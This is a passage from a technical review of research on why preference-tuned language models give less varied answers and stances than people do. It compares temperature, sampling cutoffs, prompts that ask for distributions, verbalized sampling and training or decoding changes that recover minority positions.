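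Descriptions can't supply all the missing variety, because people who fit the same description disagree. Ziaei estimates that a model that always gave the average answer for each description would have about 31% of the human standard deviation, or roughly a tenth of the variance. The other nine-tenths is variation among people who fit the same description. To reproduce it, a model would have to give different answers to the same prompt, as it would at a temperature of 1 if its probabilities matched people's.

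Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found that more detailed persona descriptions can make a model's answers more varied. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item questionnaire about whether people insist on finding the best option when they choose. Each item has five possible answers, so the highest possible entropy is 2.32 bits per item. Without a persona, the model's answers had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real respondents. About 60% of the model's answers were the midpoint, and it never used the second or fourth option. When each prompt included a real person's answers to a 44-item personality test, the entropy rose to 2.01 bits at the same temperature.

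They write that raising the temperature never produces a comparable improvement, but their temperature sweep measures how well the model reproduces the correlation between two questionnaires, not entropy. For example, people who score high on one questionnaire may also score high on the other. They raised the temperature by up to 0.4 above each model's default, to 1.4 for Gemma 4 31B and 1.2 for Llama and Qwen 3.8 27B. The average error rose from 0.406 to 0.473 in Gemma, from 0.254 to 0.363 in Llama and from 0.228 to 0.314 in Qwen.

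Each average covers only six pairs of questionnaires with 40 simulated people per pair, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but all three models got worse at both steps. Random answers tend to weaken links between questionnaires, so a higher temperature could have increased this error even if it brought the entropy of the answers closer to that of human answers. The result is good evidence that raising the temperature makes simulated people less coherent, but weak evidence about whether it brings back missing answers.

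The questionnaire also isn't about a contested issue, and raters have no obvious reason to penalise a model for saying it settles for the second-best option. A persona might change the answers less on a question where tuning has strongly favoured one side. Lee and Wang report these entropies for only one model.

### More spread without a better match

More variety helps only if the additional answers match what people say, in about the right proportions. In Ziaei's temperature test, the spread of Qwen's answers for the seven non-Western countries rose from 59% to 64% of the human level, but the answers got no closer to people's. Ziaei interprets the increase as added noise.

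A separate test on GPT-4o shows that the spread of answers can grow without their distribution becoming more accurate. Ziaei asked the model to answer as one randomly drawn person who fits the description, and sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The spread rose from 0.61 to 0.68 of the human level, but the distance from the human distribution stayed at 0.63. When the model wrote out a probability for each option and a program sampled from those, the spread rose to 1.34 and the distance fell to 0.57. The answers matched people's better overall but were more varied than theirs. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, they had twice the human spread.

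Lee and Wang's results have the same weakness at the level of individuals. On the questionnaire about finding the best option, conditioning on a personality test brought the entropy close to the human figure. But when they conditioned the model on each of eight other questionnaires, its simulated scores on this one had an average correlation of −0.02 with the same people's real scores. The model produced a realistic variety of answers without assigning them to the right people. This may not matter to a user who only wants to see the range of possible answers, but it would matter to a researcher who wants to know which people hold a minority position.

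*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) explains that raising the temperature also tends to move the average answer towards the middle of a scale, because it evens out the probabilities of the options. For example, if a model gives the four points of a scale probabilities of 81%, 16%, 2% and 1%, its average answer is 1.23. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 58%, 26%, 9% and 6%, and the average rises to 1.64. This improves the match if people's average is 1.6, but if it is 1.2, the model's answers become more varied while its estimate of public opinion gets worse.

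Abels and colleagues correct for this with a second factor. If $p_k$ is the original probability of option $k$, the corrected probability is

$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{ck},$$

where they choose the number $c$ so that the average answer stays where it was. They simulated ten countries, from Ghana to Iceland, with personas built from real respondents' stated values, and fitted the temperature for each question on the other questions. Without this step, the answers of the models they tested had much less variance than people's. With it, the variance came much closer to the human level, and the average answers didn't change.

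This is the most favourable result for temperature among these experiments, but it doesn't help with a suppressed side of a yes-or-no question. With only two options, the average determines the share of each, so a correction that preserves the average also preserves the shares. If the model gives "no" 2%, the corrected distribution does too, whatever the temperature. The method works on longer scales because answers can be spread in many ways around the same average. It assumes that the model's average is about right and only the spread is wrong, but preference tuning can distort both.

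### Which of these experiments tested a cutoff

Among these five groups, only Wu and colleagues varied top-p, and none varied min-p. Slocum and colleagues compared only two temperatures in their test on political statements. Most of the experimental evidence on how cutoffs affect positions therefore comes from the book reviews, which concern sentiment about books rather than politics or ethics. The reviews also come from models released in 2023 and early 2024.

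In theory, the best chance of recovering a minority answer comes from a temperature above 1 followed by a min-p cutoff, on a forced-choice question where that answer is still more likely than the unusable tokens. None of the five studies tried this with an ordinary sampler. Abels and colleagues came closest by taking the model's probabilities for the valid option numbers and ignoring every other token. This works like a perfect cutoff, because raising the temperature can then move probability only to real answers. Essays and book reviews have no such list of valid next words, and in that kind of writing Llama 2 chat lost half its output at a temperature of 1.5.

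## Changes to the prompt or the training that reach suppressed positions

A tuned model that never argues against compulsory voting may be unable to make that argument, or may just be very unlikely to make it when asked the plain question. Repeated sampling has trouble distinguishing these cases, because both produce a long run of yes answers. A different prompt can help, because the earlier probabilities were all conditional on one question, $x$. A new prompt $x'$ replaces $M(\text{no}\mid x)$ with $M(\text{no}\mid x')$, which may be far larger, whereas a cutoff can only use the probabilities under $x$.

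### Asking for the distribution instead of an answer

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested this on opinions. They took 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales and had models answer each one as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They then asked the models once per question, without personas, what share of the population would choose each option.

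The table gives the distance from real survey answers, as the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The middle column is for a version with varied prompts, explained below.

| Model | One answer per persona | Same, with varied prompts | Distribution in one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
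| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Asking GPT-4o for the distribution more than halved the error compared with using personas, and took one request instead of 100. The choice of personas doesn't explain the difference, because the error was 0.48 even when Jang and colleagues drew them from the people who had answered each question. The advantage also wasn't limited to questions where the model was well informed. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its description had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

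The advantage is less certain for yes-or-no questions. On eight two-option questions, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.14 for the Llama model, from 0.15 to 0.09 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.20 to 0.18 for Qwen3. With four options, it fell by between 0.11 and 0.21.

### Drawing from a distribution that the prompt states

Jang and colleagues gave models a distribution and asked for one draw from it, to see where the sampling goes wrong. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, and when the percentages were swapped, it answered B in all 200. With the original percentages, the logits of the two letters differed by 14.75, which gives odds of about 2.5 million to 1 in favor of A. Recovering a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would give B a probability of only 0.06%.

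Base models did better at this task, though not well. Averaged over five target distributions, the error rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the instruction-tuned model for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, the error grew with each training stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Mistral's tuned model reportedly had SFT but no RLHF, so preference tuning isn't the only possible cause.

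The prompts for the base models included three worked examples and those for the tuned models included none, which could explain part of the gap. In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues removed that difference by keeping the prompt fixed and adding the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model a quarter at a time. For Qwen2.5, the error rose at every step, from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them.

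GPT-4o was almost exactly right when asked to write out the stated distribution or a list of draws that matches it. This is weak evidence that the model had learned the distribution, because the prompt contained the numbers. The survey result is stronger evidence because the model had to supply the percentages itself.

### Varying the prompt on opinion questions

Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person, which a single distribution can't provide. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and where the persona appeared in the prompt between calls. This reduced GPT-4o's error by 21% with the same number of calls.

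They also tried sampler settings on 13 of the 100 questions, which allows a direct comparison:

| Change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p from 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.490 | 0.489 |
| Temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.479 | 0.463 |
| Varied prompts | 0.481 | 0.374 |

In the closest published test of a wider cutoff against a changed prompt on opinions, removing a strict cutoff did practically nothing, raising the temperature helped slightly, and rewording the question helped much more. The test covers one model and few questions, and it leaves out min-p. It also measures overall error, so an answer could go from 0% to 1% without visibly changing the result.

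Shuffling the options could also spread the answers simply because the model favours a certain position in the list, as Phi-3-mini did. Jang and colleagues checked for this kind of noise by comparing personas from the two main American parties. Varying the prompts raised the correlation between the personas' Democrat-Republican differences and those in the real survey from 0.57 to 0.68. Pure noise should have blurred those differences. Rephrasing alone, with the options in their usual order, also gave 56% of the full improvement on the 13 questions.

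### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* attributes part of the loss of diversity to raters' preference for familiar text. It proposes a prompt that works much like a request for a distribution. The user adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" to the task, and a program can then pick one of the five at random or using the stated probabilities.

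The method relies on the most likely reply changing with the request. When a user asks for one joke about coffee, the most likely reply is one particular joke. When the user asks for five, the most likely reply is a list of five different jokes, so the sampler can produce variety without picking an unlikely token.

The paper's main tests cover poems, stories and jokes, with results averaged over several models. The scores below measure how much the answers differ in meaning, up to a maximum of 100.

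| Task | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full prompt, which asks for a list of answers with probabilities, raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and, according to the paper, recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of the gain, so the probabilities matter less than the method's name suggests. Human raters saw a similar pattern in jokes, scoring variety at 1.83 out of 4 for single answers, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

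The user can also ask for five answers that each have a probability below some threshold. Diversity rose as the threshold fell from 1 to 0.001. This suits someone looking for a minority stance, because the prompt asks directly for unusual answers. However, all five answers may take the same position. A model could, for example, give five different arguments for compulsory voting.

With verbalized sampling, smaller models wrote somewhat worse text when they had to produce several answers at once. Quality also dropped when a single reply had to hold too many answers, so the experiments used five. The main experiments didn't include opinions. The closest task was simulated conversations about giving to charity, where the method brought donations closer to those of real people. Jang and colleagues tested it on 100 survey questions, where its error was 0.23, statistically indistinguishable from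 the 0.22 of their own method of requesting a distribution.

### What the stated probabilities mean

When a model writes "No (probability 0.3)", it generates the 0.3 token by token, like the rest of the reply, without calculating how often it would answer no. The figure can differ greatly from how often the same model answers no when it has to choose, as GPT-4o's 200 identical answers show.

The draws in a list still aren't independent samples. When GPT-4o listed 20 imaginary coin tosses, it tended to alternate heads and tails, and the order of the items was nearly the same in every list. Lists of five came much closer to the target than lists of one, which did as badly as ordinary sampling. Evidently, the earlier items guide the model toward what is still missing.

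So the stated probabilities need checking against something outside the model. Checks against data on human behaviour are mostly encouraging. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that written-out distributions tended to match human data better than repeated sampling did on nine behavioural science tasks. In Ziaei's test with GPT-4o, the written-out distributions were also closer to people's answers, but they were much too spread out.

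Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open models state how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. As the researchers repeated the request, each model's top-rated destinations settled quickly. But the answers differed more between Llama models of different sizes than they did within any one model when the prompt changed. Since models can give stable answers that contradict each other, stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

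The percentages that models state may be too coarse for minority positions. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which models asked for their confidence mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. If models round shares of opinion in the same way, a position held by 2% of people will come out as 0% or 5%. This would matter to a user estimating how many people oppose compulsory voting, but not to one who only wants to read the case against it.

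### Using prompts to find the cause

Suppose 300 plain requests with all cutoffs off produce no answer against compulsory voting, but a request for the main positions in the debate produces a competent case against it. The model can evidently write that case. It is missing from the ordinary answers because it has a low probability under the plain question, and a wider cutoff can't raise that probability.

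The second prompt is a better test if it doesn't name the missing stance. "Argue against compulsory voting" supplies the stance, so a good reply shows only that the model has the arguments. With "What positions do people hold on this, and how common is each?", the model has to produce the stance itself. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may have been trained to avoid the subject or may need a different phrasing. Jang and colleagues also point out that varied prompts can't add options that the model's distribution excludes.

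A successful prompt doesn't change the model either, so the next user who asks the plain question gets the same 98/2 split. Changing the split requires different training, or another model to supply some of the words.

### Soft Preference Learning

With Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues put their separate weights for entropy ($\alpha$) and for the pull towards the reference model ($\beta$) into practice. In the version based on DPO, training maximises the average over preference pairs of

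$$\ln\sigma\left(\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $a$ is the preferred answer and $b$ the rejected one. Ordinary DPO is the case $\alpha=\beta$.

If raters split 60/40, the best value for the expression in the large brackets is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. If the reference odds are also even, the second term is zero, and the new model's log-odds for the favoured answer equal $0.405/\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises the minority answer's probability from 1.7% to 11.6%.

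Slocum and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and trained chat models with $\alpha$ from 1 to 11 times as large. Output never became mostly nonsense, but quality declined, and the best results came well below $\alpha=1$, the value for proportional representation. They suggest that some of the raters' disagreement is error, which a high $\alpha$ preserves. Another possible reason is that, at $\alpha=1$, the formula for the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 0.1. If two texts have the same reward and one is 1,000 times less likely than the other under the reference model, it ends up only half as likely. This weakens the model's tendency to produce fluent text along with its political leanings.

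The test of the method on stances used the Political Compass statements. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, the spread of scores on the median statement was about the same as for the DPO model at temperature 1.4, and the text was much more coherent. This is the best evidence here that a change in training can widen the range of positions in free text. But the spread also grows when answers move between "disagree" and "strongly disagree", so it doesn't show how many answers changed sides, and the test included no human answers for comparison. Fluent answers may also be inaccurate. One sample answer attributes a quotation, with a page number, to Frantz Fanon, and the scoring didn't check whether it was genuine.

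On two multiple-choice knowledge tests, DPO made the model overconfident: the probabilities it gave to option letters were too high for how often it was right. Raising $\alpha$ reduced this error to below its level before DPO and kept accuracy similar. Soft Preference Learning solved 58.3% of the hardest grade-school mathematics problems within 128 attempts, compared with 54.1% for the best plain temperature setting. But when both methods also used min-p, DPO did better on these problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on a harder set.

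Variety lowers accuracy when a user wants only one answer. On easy problems, the share solved at the first attempt fell from 34.2% with DPO to 24.3% when $\alpha$ was just 1.1 times $\beta$. Each value of $\alpha$ also needs its own training run, so the person using the finished model can't adjust it.

### Drawing some words from the base model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switch between the base and tuned models during writing without changing either model. In their best version, the tuned model supplies the next word if its top candidate is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model supplies the word if the probability of its own top candidate is below a set threshold, and the tuned model supplies it if not. A higher threshold gives the base model more of the words.

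This rule seems better suited to recovering a suppressed stance than one based on the tuned model's uncertainty. Suppose the base model opens with "Yes" 30% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, while the tuned model opens with "No" 1% of the time. The tuned model has little uncertainty about the first word, but the base model has enough that, with a threshold of 0.5, the base model picks that word and "No" appears 30% of the time. The tuned model can then write much of the argument that follows. In the experiments, the base model's share was highest at the start of an answer, where an opening "Yes" or "No" would settle the stance.

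Wang and colleagues compared the method with top-p and min-p on open-ended chat requests, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the method's answers matched min-p's in quality, 15% of the comparisons between them fell in the range the researchers regard as diverse, against 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. Switching between two tuned models gave little benefit, which supports the idea that the extra variety comes from the base model. People judged the content of the combined model's sets of answers more varied than the tuned model's in 77% of cases on one set of prompts and 58% on another.

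None of these tests covered stances. Their prompts asked for things like stories, travel suggestions and ordinary chat, and a base model that offers more holiday destinations won't necessarily offer both sides of a political question. If the base model's answers on compulsory voting are lopsided, the results will be lopsided too.

The method also requires running two models side by side. At high thresholds, answers tend to stop too soon because one of the models ends the text early. Wang and colleagues warn that greater variety could also bring back harmful output, and they recommend the usual content filters. A user can't apply the method to a closed model whose developer hasn't released the base version.
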